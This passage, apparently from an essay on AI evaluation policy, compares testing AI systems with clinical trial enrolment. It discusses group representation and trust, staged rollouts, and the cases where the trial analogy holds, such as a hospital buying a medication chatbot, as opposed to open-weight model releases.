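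But scripted tests lack one benefit of enrolment. Members of a group may trust results more if people like them took part. Hu and colleagues note that Black people still make up a smaller share of participants in trials approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) than of the population. They cite *Representation and Extrapolation*, a 2022 working paper by Marcella Alsan and colleagues. In its survey experiments, physicians who treat Black patients were more willing to prescribe a drug if the trial's participants were representative. Black patients were also more likely to believe that such a drug would work for them.

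Lack of trust could harm a group more than imperfect testing does. Suppose release would benefit each member of the smallest group by 0.3, but a fifth of them avoid the system because nobody like them took part in the tests. The group then loses an average of 0.06 per member, more than six times its maximum regret of 0.009 from a wrong release decision. If testing with real members would lead even a third of those people to use the system, replacing many scripted tests with a few human ones could be worthwhile. The survey experiments were about medicines, so the effect on trust in AI systems could be larger or smaller.

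Members of a group can also help decide what to test. The FDA's Patient Representative Program, which grew out of activism during the AIDS epidemic, recruits and trains patients to advise on the design of trials, the outcomes they measure and the balance of risks and benefits. Lenhart proposes a similar programme for people affected by AI decisions, starting with government purchasing and technical standards. Their advice could improve the values of *B* and *L* used in the allocation. Lenhart warns that participation can become merely symbolic if the people consulted cannot influence the decision.

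The ethics of enrolment apply more directly to staged rollouts. The first users of a new system bear the risk of undiscovered faults, and their experience protects later users. Researchers running a trial would normally have to explain those risks and get each participant's consent, but a developer who learns from a staged rollout may do neither. If the developer starts with a small group in order to learn about that group quickly, its members bear more than their share of the risk. A complete calculation would add their expected losses during the rollout to the regret of the final decision.

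### Where the comparison holds

The trial model fits an organization that buys a finished AI system better than it fits the system's developer. Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines in three languages. The hospital cannot retrain the model, so it tests the chatbot only to decide whether to use it. Bad answers mainly harm the patient who asked, and few patients have a reason to trick the chatbot. The hospital knows which languages its patients speak and can offer the chatbot in some languages but not others. If the contract also fixes the model version for a year, all the main assumptions are at least roughly true, and the hospital can use the minimax-regret allocation much as a trial designer would.

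A developer can create conditions similar to those of a clinical trial late in its process by freezing the model after the last repair, testing it on fresh conversations and repeating the tests whenever the model or its use changes substantially. Misuse and harm to non-users need separate tests, weighted by the harm a failure could cause.

The comparison with a clinical trial is weakest for a general-purpose model whose weights the developer plans to publish. The developer must make a single release decision for all groups, attackers can modify the model, and nobody can withdraw it if monitoring reveals a problem. Enrolment formulas can still help measure how well the model serves ordinary users, but the decision to publish may depend mostly on harms that tests with those users do not measure.
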